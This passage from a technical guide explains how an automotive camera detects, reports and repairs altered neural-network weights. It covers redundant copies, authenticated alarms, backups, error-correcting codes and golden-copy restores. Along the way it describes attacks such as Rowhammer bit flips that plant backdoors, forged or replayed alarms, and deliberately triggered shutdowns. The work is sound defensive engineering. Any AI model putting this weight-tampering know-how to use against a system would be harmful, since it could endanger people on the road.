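| Same network in a different number format | Also an attack that flips the same bit in both copies | Small differences in the scores |
| Same structure, trained separately | Also a backdoor in one weight file | Different answers to some difficult images |
| Different structure and training data | Also some poisoned data and shared training errors | Usually the most |

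Separately trained networks can disagree often. Suppose each is correct for 96 per cent of images and their errors are independent. One will be right and the other wrong for

2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 7.7 per cent

of images, or more than twice a second at 30 frames a second. The strict counter would then trip in about two thirds of all one-second periods, although nobody had touched the weights. Real networks tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images, which lowers the rate of disagreement but also reduces the benefit of having two.

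A looser limit avoids most of these false alarms but misses smaller attacks. It triggers the alarm only after 11 disagreements in a second, which would be rare if they occurred at random. But a confusing scene can last several seconds, so the same disagreement may repeat in every frame. For example, strong glare at a tunnel entrance might set off the alarm each time the car passes.

Copies with the same weights can also give slightly different results. Computers round floating-point numbers after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two copies may add numbers in a different order if they run on different chips or divide the work differently between processor cores.

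Integer sums come out the same in any order, as long as the total fits in the space provided. Two copies of an 8-bit network that run the same compiled code on the same type of accelerator should therefore produce exactly the same scores. The comparator can then treat any difference as a fault, without a tolerance or a counter. If some operations still use floating point, the manufacturer has to make them run in the same order every time.

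For the camera, two identical 8-bit copies with an exact comparison are probably the best starting point. A manufacturer that is also worried about a bad signed file could add a smaller, separately trained network that detects only large obstacles close to the car. It could run a few times a second and raise an alarm only if it repeatedly detected something that both main copies missed.

While the two copies are on different versions during an update, their scores will legitimately differ, and an exact comparison would fail on almost every frame. The security processor can read from the signed manifests which version each copy should be running, and switch the comparator to a looser limit until both have updated. It should also set a deadline for returning to the exact comparison, or an attacker could keep the looser limit in place indefinitely by blocking the second update.

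## Sending the alarm to other copies and reaching a safe state

When a digest check fails, the braking software is still acting on the altered model's output. The alarm has to reach a component that can block that output, and the backup has to pass its own check before it takes over.

Suppose the camera's model has 1,024 blocks of 4,096 bytes, as in the earlier example. The check on block 417 of the main model fails because a weight has changed from 5 to −123.

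### What the message contains

A signal on a single wire is enough to block an output, but the backup needs more information to decide what to do next.

| Field | Size | What the receiver uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copy | 1 byte | Blocking the right output |
| Block number | 2 bytes | Checking the same block in its own copy first |
| Model version | 4 bytes | Recognising an update in progress |
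| Time of the failed check | 8 bytes | Ignoring an alarm that arrives too late |
| Time the block last passed | 8 bytes | Finding earlier outputs that may be wrong |
| Counter | 8 bytes | Rejecting a repeated message |
| Expected and found digests | 64 bytes | Comparing the fault with any fault in its own copy |
| Message authentication code | 16 bytes | Rejecting a forged message |

This adds up to 111 bytes. CAN, the most common network inside cars, carries 8 bytes of data per message, and its newer version, CAN FD, carries 64. Without the digests, the alarm is 47 bytes and fits in one CAN FD message. The digests can follow in further messages, each with its own counter and code.

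AUTOSAR, a consortium of carmakers and suppliers, has a standard format for reporting security events. Its *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Protocol* (2024) covers sending them from a manager program in one of a car's computers to a central reporter. *AutoSar IDS Architecture* (2025) describes each message as an event frame, optionally followed by a timestamp, context data and a signature. The alarm could carry the block number and digests in the context data.

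This format is better suited to records for later investigation than to urgent alarms. In AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager for Adaptive Platform* (2023), the manager passes events through a chain of filters, which could delay or drop the first report of a changed weight. The camera should therefore block the output by a direct route and also send the standard report.

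### Rejecting forged and repeated alarms

Anyone who can forge an alarm can switch off the camera's main model without touching its weights. An attacker who can't forge one might record a genuine alarm, perhaps during a workshop test, and resend it when the vehicle is on the road.

AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) deals with both problems. The sender computes

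code = MAC_K(identifier ‖ message ‖ full counter)

and the receiver does the same calculation and compares the results. To save space, the sender can transmit only part of the code and the lowest bits of the counter. One standard profile sends 24 bits of the code and 8 bits of the counter.

Suppose the last message the receiver accepted had the counter 1000, whose lowest eight bits are 232. The next message carries 233, so the receiver calculates the full counter as 1001. If an attacker resends the old message, which carries 232, the receiver calculates the full counter as 1256, the next number with the same lowest eight bits. The message's code was computed with 1000, so it doesn't match the code for 1256, and the receiver rejects the message.

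A 24-bit code is rather short for an alarm that can switch off a safety function. An attacker who sends 1,000 random guesses a second would succeed after about 4.7 hours on average. With a 64-bit code, the average is nearly 600 million years. AUTOSAR cites guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that codes of at least 64 bits generally give enough protection against guessing.

Sending only part of the counter can also make a receiver reject genuine alarms. If the camera sends 30 authenticated messages a second and a receiver misses more than about 8.5 seconds of them, the eight transmitted bits will have wrapped around and the receiver will work out the wrong counter. *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* proposes a profile that resynchronises the two sides faster. The alarm in the table avoids the problem by carrying the whole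 counter.

Two settings in the AUTOSAR standard are unsafe for sending the alarm. One profile uses no counter, so it can't stop repeated messages, and an optional override accepts messages that fail authentication.

A message authentication code also lets every receiver forge messages, because the sender and receivers use the same key to create and check the code. If malware takes over the backup's virtual machine and finds the key, it can send a forged alarm about the main model that passes the check. The security processor should therefore share a different key with each receiver or use digital signatures, which the AUTOSAR protocol also supports but which can't be shortened.

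### Routes for the alarm

The alarm can travel by several routes, and the camera should use at least two that don't fail for the same reason.

The security processor can send a hardware interrupt to the brake controller over its own wire, which doesn't depend on any virtual machine.

The hypervisor can also inject an event into the backup's virtual machine, where the operating system receives it as a device interrupt. Delivery takes longer if the backup is waiting for a shared processor core, so the backup should have its own core.

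With shared memory, the security processor writes the alarm to an area that the virtual machines can read but not change. This is fast, but the virtual machines have to keep checking the area for an alarm. A network message can reach another computer in the car, as long as it doesn't pass through software that the attacker controls.

With a heartbeat, the security processor sends a short authenticated message after every completed round of checks, and the receiver treats a missing message as an alarm. An attacker who stops these messages therefore sets off the alarm. The heartbeat has to come from the security processor, because malware in the main model's virtual machine could easily keep sending "all is well".

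| Route | If the main model's virtual machine is compromised | If the hypervisor is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt wired to the brake controller | Works | Works |
| Event injected into the backup's machine | Works | Fails |
| Shared, read-only memory | Works | May fail, because the hypervisor controls what each machine can see |
| Network message | Works if it bypasses that machine | Works if the security processor has its own connection |
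| Missing heartbeat | Works | Works if the receiver is on a separate computer |

An alarm sent only to the altered model's own virtual machine is useless if malware controls that machine, because the malware can ignore it.

OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, combines an interrupt with a heartbeat. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes a circuit called the alert handler, which collects warnings from the rest of the chip. The alert handler first sends an interrupt to the processor. If the processor doesn't answer in time, perhaps because it has crashed or an attacker controls it, a timer starts up to four stages of stronger action. The chip's designer chooses the actions, such as sending an interrupt that software can't switch off, erasing secret keys or resetting the chip.

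In one example, the handler waits 10,000 clock cycles for a response and then runs stages of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 cycles. The whole sequence would take about 11 milliseconds on a 100 MHz chip, or a third of the time between camera frames.

The alert handler also tests its wiring by sending a test signal, or ping, to each source of warnings at random times. If no reply comes, it raises an alert. The circuits that carry out the emergency actions also receive pings and act on their own if the pings stop for too long, so disabling the alert handler doesn't prevent the response. Each signal uses two wires that should always carry opposite values, which helps the chip detect a cut or forced wire.

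### Blocking the output: the Sant'Anna architecture

*A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, by Biondi, Nesti and colleagues at Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, describes a system in which a hypervisor separates two virtual machines. One runs Linux and several different neural networks. The other runs a small real-time operating system and a simple, conventional controller. Only the second virtual machine can operate the motors or brakes, so the neural networks never control them directly.

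The networks send their outputs across to the second machine, which combines them by vote. A program there then decides whether to use the result or switch to the simple controller. Three monitors can force the switch:

- The functional monitor looks for dangerous outputs and for outputs that are late or missing.
- The security monitor, in the hypervisor, looks for intrusions.
- The health monitor, also in the hypervisor, looks for crashes and hardware faults.

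A weight alarm would be another input to the security monitor, which can force the switch even when the functional monitor detects nothing wrong, as with a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

The original design was a proposal. Cittadini, Marinoni and colleagues (2023) developed a related version for drones in *Supporting AI-powered real-time cyber-physical systems on heterogeneous platforms via hypervisor technology*. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) later built and measured two systems of this kind in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*.

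One system balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. Every 2 milliseconds, a monitor computed how close the pendulum was to the point where a simple controller could no longer steady it. The monitor also checked that the neural network was still sending new outputs. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched from the neural network to the simple controller, which steadied the pendulum.

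The other was a small rover that drove down a corridor. Its neural network could normally request at most 1 metre per second. To imitate an attack, the researchers doubled the network's output. The rover weaved more and came closer to the walls, but the safe virtual machine limited its speed there, and it reached the end without a collision. In a separate test, they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the safe machine ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

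The two machines on the rover exchanged data through a pair of one-way buffers in shared memory. In 10,000 tests with a 64-byte message, more than 99 per cent of round trips took 10 microseconds or less. A 47-byte weight alarm could travel the same way.

These monitors caught bad behaviour that a simple sensor could measure, such as driving too close to a wall, but they didn't check any weights. The safe machine on the rover used only LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, so it could detect an obstacle that an altered network missed. A car whose only forward sensor is a camera has no such independent check. Nesti and colleagues also describe a hypervisor that can shut down a compromised virtual machine and restore a trusted backup, but they didn't test this feature.

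A weight alarm needs a different rule for handing control back. The pendulum's neural network regained control once the simple controller had brought the pendulum close to upright, but a model with altered weights would still be altered at that point. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the older form of this architecture leaves the simple controller in charge permanently. For the camera, the main model should stay blocked until the security processor has reloaded and checked the model's weights.

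### What the backup should do

The brake controller can block the main model's output as soon as the alarm's authentication code checks out. The backup then has to go through these steps:

1. The security processor checks block 417 in the backup, then the biases and scales, then everything else. At 100 MB a second, this takes 42 milliseconds.
2. It compares the backup's version with the one in the signed manifest.
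3. It checks the weight file in flash, which shows whether a restart would be safe. This can happen after the takeover.
4. The camera switches to the backup, continues with limits or turns the assistance function off.

The result of the checks usually shows how far the alteration has spread.

| Result | Likely extent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Backup and flash file both pass | Only the main model's copy in memory | Backup takes over |
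| Backup passes, flash file fails | A shared file that changed after the backup loaded | Backup takes over, but must not restart from that file |
| Backup fails in the same block with the same wrong digest | A shared file or shared memory | Assistance off, driver warned |
| Backup fails in a different block | Two separate changes, probably an attack or failing memory | Assistance off, driver warned |
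| Backup's check doesn't finish in time | Unknown | Warnings only, no automatic braking |

The found digest is useful in the third case. The model has about 34 million bits, so if one random bit flipped in each copy, the chance that both flips hit the same bit would be about 1 in 34 million. If both copies have the same wrong digest, the changes therefore almost always have a common cause or come from an attacker who deliberately changed both copies. The security processor can also query the hypervisor to check whether both virtual machines are using the same physical memory.

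Even if the backup takes over successfully, the camera has only one working copy and nothing to compare it with. The manufacturer could let the backup keep warning the driver but require a second sensor, such as radar, to confirm an obstacle before the car brakes.

Choosing these responses in advance is safer than letting software pick from a general list like the one in the Apex patents, because the software may have less than a tenth of a second to decide.

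### When no backup is running: the Apollo experiment

Running two copies of a large model may take too much computing power. Lucchetti, Graczyk and Völp (2023), in *Toward resilient autonomous driving*, faced this problem at the University of Luxembourg when they added fault protection to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

Apollo passes data through a chain of modules. Perception detects obstacles, Prediction estimates where they will go, Planning chooses a path, and Control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking commands. A failure in one module can disrupt all the modules after it.

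The Control module used only 0.07 GiB of memory, so the researchers ran three copies and added a short voting program that compared commands arriving within the same 5 milliseconds and passed on a result when two copies agreed. In a simulated two-minute drive through ten busy intersections, the car followed a stable path even though one copy produced random commands throughout. Voting added 2 milliseconds of delay, and late answers caused the program to skip fewer than 0.05 per cent of votes.

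The resources this protection needs grow quickly, because surviving f faulty copies takes 2f + 1 copies in total, or five for two faults. The three copies were also identical and relied on the same operating system, so one flaw there could affect them all.

The Perception module's neural networks needed 6.71 GiB of graphics memory, too much to run three copies at once. The researchers restarted the module instead, which took about 3.7 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 103 metres in that time. To cover the gap, they saved the Prediction module's latest forecast of each obstacle's position over the next 8 seconds and fed it back into the system during the restart.

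On a quiet road, the simulated car drove on without disruption. In another test, the restart began one second before the car reached a busy intersection. The system rated the scene too unpredictable to use the saved forecast, so the car stopped until Perception was running again.

That second result matters more for a weight alarm because it shows a system choosing between limited operation and a stop according to the situation. But Lucchetti and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate the method thoroughly. They also triggered the restarts deliberately, without an attack on the weights.

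If altered weights caused the restart, the latest forecast might be wrong, so the system should go back to one made before the altered block last passed its check. If detection takes at most half a second, an 8-second forecast still has at least 7.5 seconds left, about twice as long as the restart takes.

### Discarding a result without stopping: Tesla's patent

Restarting a model after every error would interrupt it unnecessarily. *System and Method for Handling Errors in a Vehicle Neural Network Processor*, a Tesla patent (Hsiong, Talpes and colleagues, 2021), describes a chip that can discard one result and continue.

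The chip checks an error-detecting code, such as a CRC, when it reads the network's weights from memory. The patent's reason for checking weights in particular is that they can stay in memory for hours, long enough for heat to flip a bit, while sensor data stays there for less than a second.

If a check fails, the chip changes the signal on an error pin and records the type of error. Other circuits read the record and respond:

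- After a data error, such as a changed weight, the calculation continues, but the system marks the result as tainted and ignores it.
- After a program error, such as an invalid instruction, the chip stops the network and reloads the program.
- If the chip stops responding, it restarts. During development it pauses instead, so that engineers can inspect it.

The system can send the error signal before the calculation finishes, so the signal can arrive before the bad result. According to the patent, a car can occasionally skip a frame because it processes tens or hundreds a second, whereas sensor data can be out of date within a few hundredths of a second. The patent isn't evidence that Tesla's cars use the design.

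Skipping a tainted result works well if a bit was misread on its way from memory, because the next reading will probably be correct. But if the stored weight has changed, every later result will be tainted too. A camera that kept skipping them would produce no usable results while appearing to run normally. It should switch to the backup after a few tainted results in a row, such as three, which take a tenth of a second.

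The patent's method catches an error as the chip reads the weights for a calculation. A checker that works through the blocks in rotation may find the error only after the car has used several results. If block 417 passed at frame 500 and failed at frame 511, any result from frame 501 onwards could be wrong.

The altered model's results may also have lasting effects, because braking software usually follows each object from frame to frame. A pedestrian whom the model missed may be absent from the software's list of objects. After the alarm, the software should replace that list with one built from the backup's results, which is another reason to keep the backup running on the same images. If the car is already braking because of a suspect result, the software should use the backup's current result to decide whether to continue.

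### Forced shutdowns and false alarms

Authentication stops forged alarms, but an attacker can still cause a genuine one. Because the alarm detects every change, any change to the weights is enough to disable a copy. For example, an attacker could use Rowhammer to flip the lowest bit of an unimportant weight. Changing that weight from 5 to 4 would probably not harm the model, but the digest check would fail and the camera would block its main output.

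The camera can't safely ignore small changes, because flipping a single bit can plant a backdoor, but it can limit the damage an alarm causes. An alarm about one copy should block only that copy and make the others check themselves. It should never stop the others, because flipping one bit would then shut down the whole system.

The same rule applies between machines. In the HistoTrust design described earlier, one robot's alert reaches the others. If they all stopped, an attacker could halt a factory by altering one robot. If a carmaker switched off a model version across its fleet after one car's report, it would run the same risk on a larger scale. The carmaker's server should first ask other cars to check their own copies.

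An attacker who can change both copies can still turn the assistance off. In a car with an attentive driver, that is usually acceptable. A driverless car needs a third option that doesn't depend on either copy, such as a simple controller that uses radar or LiDAR to stop the car.

Without an attacker, most false alarms would come from authorised updates. To avoid them, the security processor should announce an update before it starts and take the copy out of service until the new reference values are ready.

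A misread block can also cause a false alarm. Reading it again takes about 0.04 milliseconds, so the security processor can do this while the brake controller is already blocking the output. If the second reading passes, the error may have been temporary or malware may have restored the weight, so the camera should stay on the backup until it has checked the whole main model.

OpenTitan can wait for a set number of alerts, 16 in its example, before it starts its emergency actions. This suits noisy warning signals, but one failed digest check should be enough to trigger the camera's response. OpenTitan's alert handler also ignores missing ping replies from parts of the chip that are asleep, and the camera's heartbeat needs a similar exception when the car is parked.

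### Adding up the time

Suppose the engineers allow half a second from a change to the weights to a safe state. The security processor checks both copies in a new random order every six frames, reading 171 blocks of each copy per frame. A changed block therefore waits at most 11 frames to be checked.

The table uses this worst case. It allows 1 millisecond for delivery, although most messages on the Sant'Anna rover took far less. The 2 milliseconds for blocking the output is based on a monitor that runs as often as the one for the pendulum.

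| Step | Time | Total so far | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the checker reads the changed block | 367 ms | 367 ms | 10.2 m |
| Finish hashing that frame's blocks | 14 ms | 381 ms | 10.6 m |
| Create, send and authenticate the alarm | 1 ms | 382 ms | 10.6 m |
| Block the main model's output | 2 ms | 384 ms | 10.7 m |
| Check the whole backup | 42 ms | 426 ms | 11.8 m |
| Wait for the backup's next result | 33 ms | 459 ms | 12.8 m |

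The total is 41 milliseconds under the limit. Four fifths of the total is the wait for the checker to reach the changed block, so a faster alarm route would make almost no difference. Checking every block in three frames instead of six would cut the total to about 273 milliseconds, but hashing would take up 84 per cent of the security processor's time instead of 42.

For 75 milliseconds after the brake controller blocks the main model, the camera has no output that has passed a check. The car travels about 2 metres in that time, and the braking software can usually use the backup's earlier results until then, treating them as provisional.

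If the backup fails its check, the camera can turn off the assistance and sound a warning at 426 milliseconds. But the car isn't yet in a safe state, because the driver still has to notice the warning and react. If that takes 1.5 seconds, the car travels another 42 metres.

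## Restoring good weights and returning a copy to service

The camera is now running on its backup. The main model's output is blocked, and the altered weight in block 417 is still −123 instead of 5. Until the main model is repaired, the car has no spare copy, and a second fault would switch the assistance off.

The table compares five ways to repair it. The times are based on an assumed model size of about 4.2 MB, flash read speed of 40 MB/s and security processor hashing speed of 100 MB/s.

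| Repair | Time | Extra storage | Accuracy afterwards | What it does not undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the flipped bits | Nanoseconds in memory hardware, longer in software | 12.5% for a standard code, none for a code hidden in the weights | Unchanged, within the code's limit | Too many flips in one place, or changes that software wrote |
| Set the damaged group to zero | Almost none | Only the record used for detection | Usually lower, by about nine points in RADAR's ResNet-18 test | The loss of the original weights |
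| Reload the golden copy | About 0.15 seconds | One full copy | Unchanged | A harmful file with a valid signature |
| Return to an earlier version | About 0.15 seconds, plus a restart of the model | One full copy per version | That of the earlier version | Flaws that later versions fixed |
| Retrain | Hours or longer | The training data | Uncertain | Poisoned data, and possibly a backdoor |

For a model this small, reloading the golden copy is usually best. The other methods are more useful when errors are frequent, the model is very large or no clean copy is available.

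### Repairing with and without a clean copy

In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) flipped one critical bit in the language model Llama 3.2 3B, which cut its score on a broad multiple-choice test from 61 to 3.2 per cent. Replacing the damaged array with a clean copy restored the full score in every case they tried.

Without a clean copy, the researchers first had to find the damage, so they slightly strengthened and weakened the contribution of each block in the model in turn. Strengthening the damaged block made the errors much worse, and weakening it reduced them. Switching that block off brought the score back to 51 per cent. This method would probably miss a backdoor, because a backdoor hardly affects ordinary answers.

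LM-Fix, the test-text method described earlier, can repair weights from a much smaller record. After an alarm, it clears the cache in case the fault is only there. It then compares each layer's output with a stored one to narrow the damage to particular rows and columns of weights, and solves equations for the missing values. For example, if the record shows that w₁ + w₂ = 8 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 11, then w₂ must be 3 and w₁ 5.

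Tahmasivand and colleagues report that this can restore up to 50 weights per layer and is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model. The records take up 1.9 to 5 per cent of the model's memory. They need protection too, because an attacker who altered them could make the repair write wrong weights.

### How an error-correcting code works

An error-correcting code stores extra check bits that show which bit has flipped. The Hamming code, one of the simplest, adds three check bits to four data bits. To store the number 5, which is 0101 in binary, it puts the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even.

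| Check | Positions in the group | Bits when storing 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

The memory therefore holds 0100101. If the bit in position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 each cover an odd number of 1s and fail, while check 1 passes. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the flip, so the hardware flips that bit back.

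When two bits flip, this code changes the wrong bit. If positions 4 and 7 flip, the data bits read 0100, or 4. Checks 1 and 2 fail, and 1 + 2 = 3, so the hardware flips the undamaged bit in position 3. The number becomes 1100, or 12, which increases the error from 1 to 7.

An eighth bit that makes the total number of 1s even solves this problem. After two flips, some checks fail but the total is still even, so the hardware can report an error that it can't repair. But three flips make the total odd, just as one flip does. If the eighth bit flips along with positions 4 and 7, the hardware again returns 12 and records a successful correction. If position 3 also flips, every check passes and the hardware returns 12 without recording an error.

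Standard error-correcting memory works on the same principle, adding eight check bits to every 64 data bits, which can hold eight 8-bit weights. The security processor should recompute the digest after any correction rather than rely on the memory's error report.

Radiation often flips several neighbouring bits at once. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) simulated strikes on six small 8-bit networks, with about a third of strikes flipping more than one bit, and measured how much damage the networks could accumulate between reloads of the golden copy. If a 5 per cent rise in prediction error was acceptable, a standard code allowed 1.62 times as much damage as no protection, but only 1.07 times as much if a 50 per cent rise was acceptable.

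Their own method tolerated about twice as much damage in both cases. It trains the network so that each row of weights roughly follows a mix of fixed wave patterns. A weight that doesn't fit the pattern is probably damaged, and the program estimates its value from the others. The method needs this training, which made one network's predictions 11.8 per cent worse even without faults. It also repairs only a temporary copy, so unless the device writes the repaired weights back, the stored ones accumulate damage until the next reload.

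### Check bits inside the weights

Standard check bits add 12.5 per cent to the memory a model needs. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to avoid this by storing the check bits in weight bits that carry no information. In the image networks examined, more than 99 per cent of the 8-bit weights were between −64 and 63, a range in which the two highest bits are always the same. For example, 5 is 00000101 and −3 is 11111101. The second-highest bit can therefore hold a check bit, and the hardware can later restore its original value by copying the highest bit.

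A group of eight weights needs seven check bits, so at least seven of its weights must be small. The researchers trained the networks further and, after each step, cut any large weight in the first seven places to 63 or −64. The accuracy of SqueezeNet, a compact network, fell from 57 to 11.5 per cent after the first cut but recovered fully with more training.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost when random bits flipped.

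| Protection | Extra storage | ResNet18, 1 bit in 10,000 | ResNet18, 1 bit in 1,000 | SqueezeNet, 1 bit in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.35 | 72.96 | 64.83 |
| One check bit per weight, faulty weights set to zero | 12.5% | 0.59 | 4.35 | 8.16 |
| Standard code | 12.5% | None | 2.80 | 5.37 |
| Code inside the weights | None | None | 2.96 | 5.19 |

Zeroing single weights worked fairly well because most weights were close to zero. The hidden code matched the standard one, but neither can repair a group with two or more flipped bits. When one bit in 1,000 flips, about 2,800 of ResNet18's 1.5 million groups contain that many. The hidden code also has no secret key, so malware that can write to the weights can compute valid check bits for the altered ones.

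### SANAI

SANAI, published in November 2026, can repair many more flips and uses a secret key. Its checking circuit, described earlier, only detects changes. A separate software part repairs them:

1. Before the model ships, a program flips 2 per cent of the bits in one layer at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. It protects the most fragile layers, which usually hold 10 to 40 per cent of the weights.
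2. It takes the top three to five bits of each protected weight and computes check bits for them in groups. For language models, a group contains the top four bits of 12 weights. These 48 bits get 88 check bits, enough to repair any 12 flips among them.
3. It hides the check bits in the lowest bits of weights in the sturdier layers, up to five in each weight.
4. On the device, software uses the key to recover the check bits and repairs the protected top bits.

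The key scrambles the check bits, so someone without it can't recover them or forge them reliably.

The key also determines which weights share a group, which matters because attacks tend to concentrate on neighbouring weights. Rahaman and colleagues made 500 targeted flips in a ResNet-18 protected by a lighter code, which can repair up to four flips per group. With neighbouring weights grouped together, 22 groups had too many flips to repair, and accuracy fell from about 95 to 10.1 per cent. When the key shuffled the weights across groups, no group had more than three of the same 500 flips, and the repaired network reached 94.9 per cent accuracy.

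SANAI was tested on ten image networks with 3.5 to 85.8 million weights and ten language models with 82 million to 13 billion. The table shows the accuracy of four image networks after random flips and repair in the protected layers.

| Network and test images | No flips | 6% of bits flipped | 12% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.8% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
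| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.6% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 62.0% | 53.2% |

The paper's summary reports an accuracy loss of about one percentage point at fault rates up to 12 per cent, which holds for some protected networks, but ViT-B/16 and EfficientNet-B0 lost eight to ten points. Even so, unprotected ResNet-18 was already no better than chance at a fault rate of 8 per cent.

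Such rates are far higher than an attacker needs, so the tests with targeted flips are more relevant to the camera. Ten flips cut the multiple-choice score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 71 to 27 per cent, and SANAI restored the exact original weights. It did the same after an attack with 1.17 million flips. Both attacks flipped only the highest bit of each weight they targeted. A group of 12 weights has only 12 such bits, so the code can repair any attack of this kind on the protected layers.

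SANAI has several limits:

- It can't repair unprotected layers. With 20 per cent of Llama-3-8B-Instruct protected, the attacked layer was left out and the score stayed at 27 per cent. With 30 per cent protected, it recovered fully.
- Compact networks recovered poorly from 500 targeted flips. On CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 reached 64.1 per cent, compared with 79.3 before the attack, and EfficientNet-B0 only 10.3 per cent.
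- Most of the random-flip tests left the hidden check bits undamaged. When flips hit those layers too, ResNet-18 reached 89.3 per cent at the 12 per cent rate, instead of 93.1.
- The sturdier layers have room for the check bits of at most about 48 per cent of the weights. Models with 4-bit weights don't have enough room.
- An attacker who has the key can put more flips in a group than the code can repair.

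Too many flips can also cause a wrong repair, as in the Hamming example. The researchers tried a version of the circuit that corrected weights itself, and it silently miscorrected 44 to 47 per cent of blocks with too many flips. It also needed a buffer as large as the whole weight file. They therefore left the repair to software.

A SANAI repair can restore a model's accuracy without restoring every bit, because it doesn't correct the lower bits or the unprotected layers. If any bits remain wrong, the model will still fail its signed digest check. SANAI could keep a damaged model on the camera usable for a short time if the backup had also failed, but the camera should reload the golden copy afterwards.

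### Protecting the golden copy

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), official US guidance on the software built into devices, covers recovery as well as protection and detection. The usual method is to restore a trusted "golden" image, as Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* explains. Microchip's *4.3 Mutable Code/Data Recovery* advises storing this image separately from the one in use and letting only authorised people start a recovery.

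The camera's golden copy should be stored in flash that only the security processor can write to, preferably on a different chip from the working file. The security processor should also restore the weights, because malware in the main operating system could change them during the transfer.

Karamat and colleagues warn that saved copies of models can be corrupted, and flash cells lose charge with age. The security processor should therefore check the golden copy against its signed digests about once a month and before every restore. If it finds a fault while the working file is still good, it can repair the golden copy from that file.

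Other components may need their own golden copies. TechTarget gives the example of a hard disk controller, which runs its own software and may need a separate recovery system. An accelerator with its own firmware may need one too, because reloading the weights won't repair altered firmware.

The version check described earlier stops the camera from restoring an old version with a known flaw, but it can also leave the camera with nothing to restore. Suppose the golden copy is version 7 and an update raises the camera's version counter to 8. If version 8 is later damaged, the camera will reject the golden copy.

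The camera should therefore write version 8 to a second golden area and check it there before raising the counter. Two golden areas take up 8.4 MB.

A manufacturer shouldn't assume that every component it buys blocks old versions. The older US guidelines for PC start-up software recommended this protection but didn't require it, according to Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193*.

### When the cause remains

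Reloading may put the weights back in the same memory row, where an attacker who has already found a weak cell can quickly flip the bit again. The security processor should load the weights into a different part of memory and stop using the old one. This only delays the attacker, who can search for another weak cell, so the program that caused the flip also has to be found and removed.

A compromised update route can also deliver the same altered file again. If that file has a valid signature, the golden copy may contain the same harmful weights.

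The damage gives some clues to its cause.

| What the camera finds | Likely cause | What to do before the copy returns to service |
|---|---|---|
| A few flipped bits in working memory, correct file in flash | Rowhammer, radiation or a failing cell | Move the weights to different memory and look for a program that could have caused the flips |
| Many changed weights in working memory, correct file in flash | Malware that can write to the weights | Reinstall the software and close the way in |
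| A changed file in flash | Malware, a thief or a technician | Replace the file and find out who could write to it |
| Correct digests but harmful behaviour | A bad file with a valid signature, or altered code | Withdraw the version, check the code and investigate the signing process |

These clues aren't proof, because malware can also change a single bit to imitate a memory fault. Fully automatic repair is still immature for hardware in general, according to a survey cited in *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026), which stresses that a system must distinguish many kinds of fault to recover properly.

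The camera should also limit automatic restores, for example to one per drive. Otherwise an attacker could keep it reloading its weights indefinitely. LM-Fix has a similar safeguard and alerts an administrator if bit flips persist.

### From evidence to service

A restore overwrites the altered weights, and a restart erases everything else in working memory. The order of the steps is therefore important.

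1. **Preserve the evidence.** The security processor saves the altered block, its physical address, both digests, the memory-error counts, and a list of running programs and recent updates. It signs this record and stores it where the main operating system can't change it. Comparing the altered block with the golden copy shows exactly which bits differ.
2. **Find the route.** The camera can compare the damage with the table above in well under a second, but a full investigation may need a workshop or the manufacturer. If only a few bits in working memory have changed, the camera can continue with the next steps during the drive. In the other cases, the main model should stay out of service until someone has removed the cause.
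3. **Restore.** The security processor checks the golden copy and loads it into a different part of memory. It should replace the whole model, because malware may have changed blocks that the checker hasn't reached yet.
4. **Verify.** It computes the digests of the loaded copy, including the biases and scales, and checks the code and address tables.
5. **Run beside the healthy copy.** The restored model processes the same images as the backup, and its scores should match exactly, but the brake controller ignores its output.
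6. **Return to service.** The security processor sends the brake controller an authenticated message to accept the main model's output again. The switch should wait until the car isn't braking.

Running the copies side by side for ten minutes gives 18,000 frames. If the scores never differ, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that any remaining fault affects fewer than about one frame in 6,000, provided faults occur at random. This test can reveal a weak memory cell that flips again, but it can't replace the digests in step 4, because a backdoor's trigger may never appear during the run.

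## Testing the system before relying on it

The camera's alarm can fail even when each part works on its own. For example, the checker may find a changed weight, but the brake controller may reject its message. In an acceptance test, testers therefore deliberately change weights in a finished camera and trace the effect of each change through to the brakes.

The safest place to test the system is a test bench, where the real camera and brake controller are connected to a simulated car. The tester plays recorded road images, alters the weights and measures the brake commands on the wire.

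### What to change and what to record

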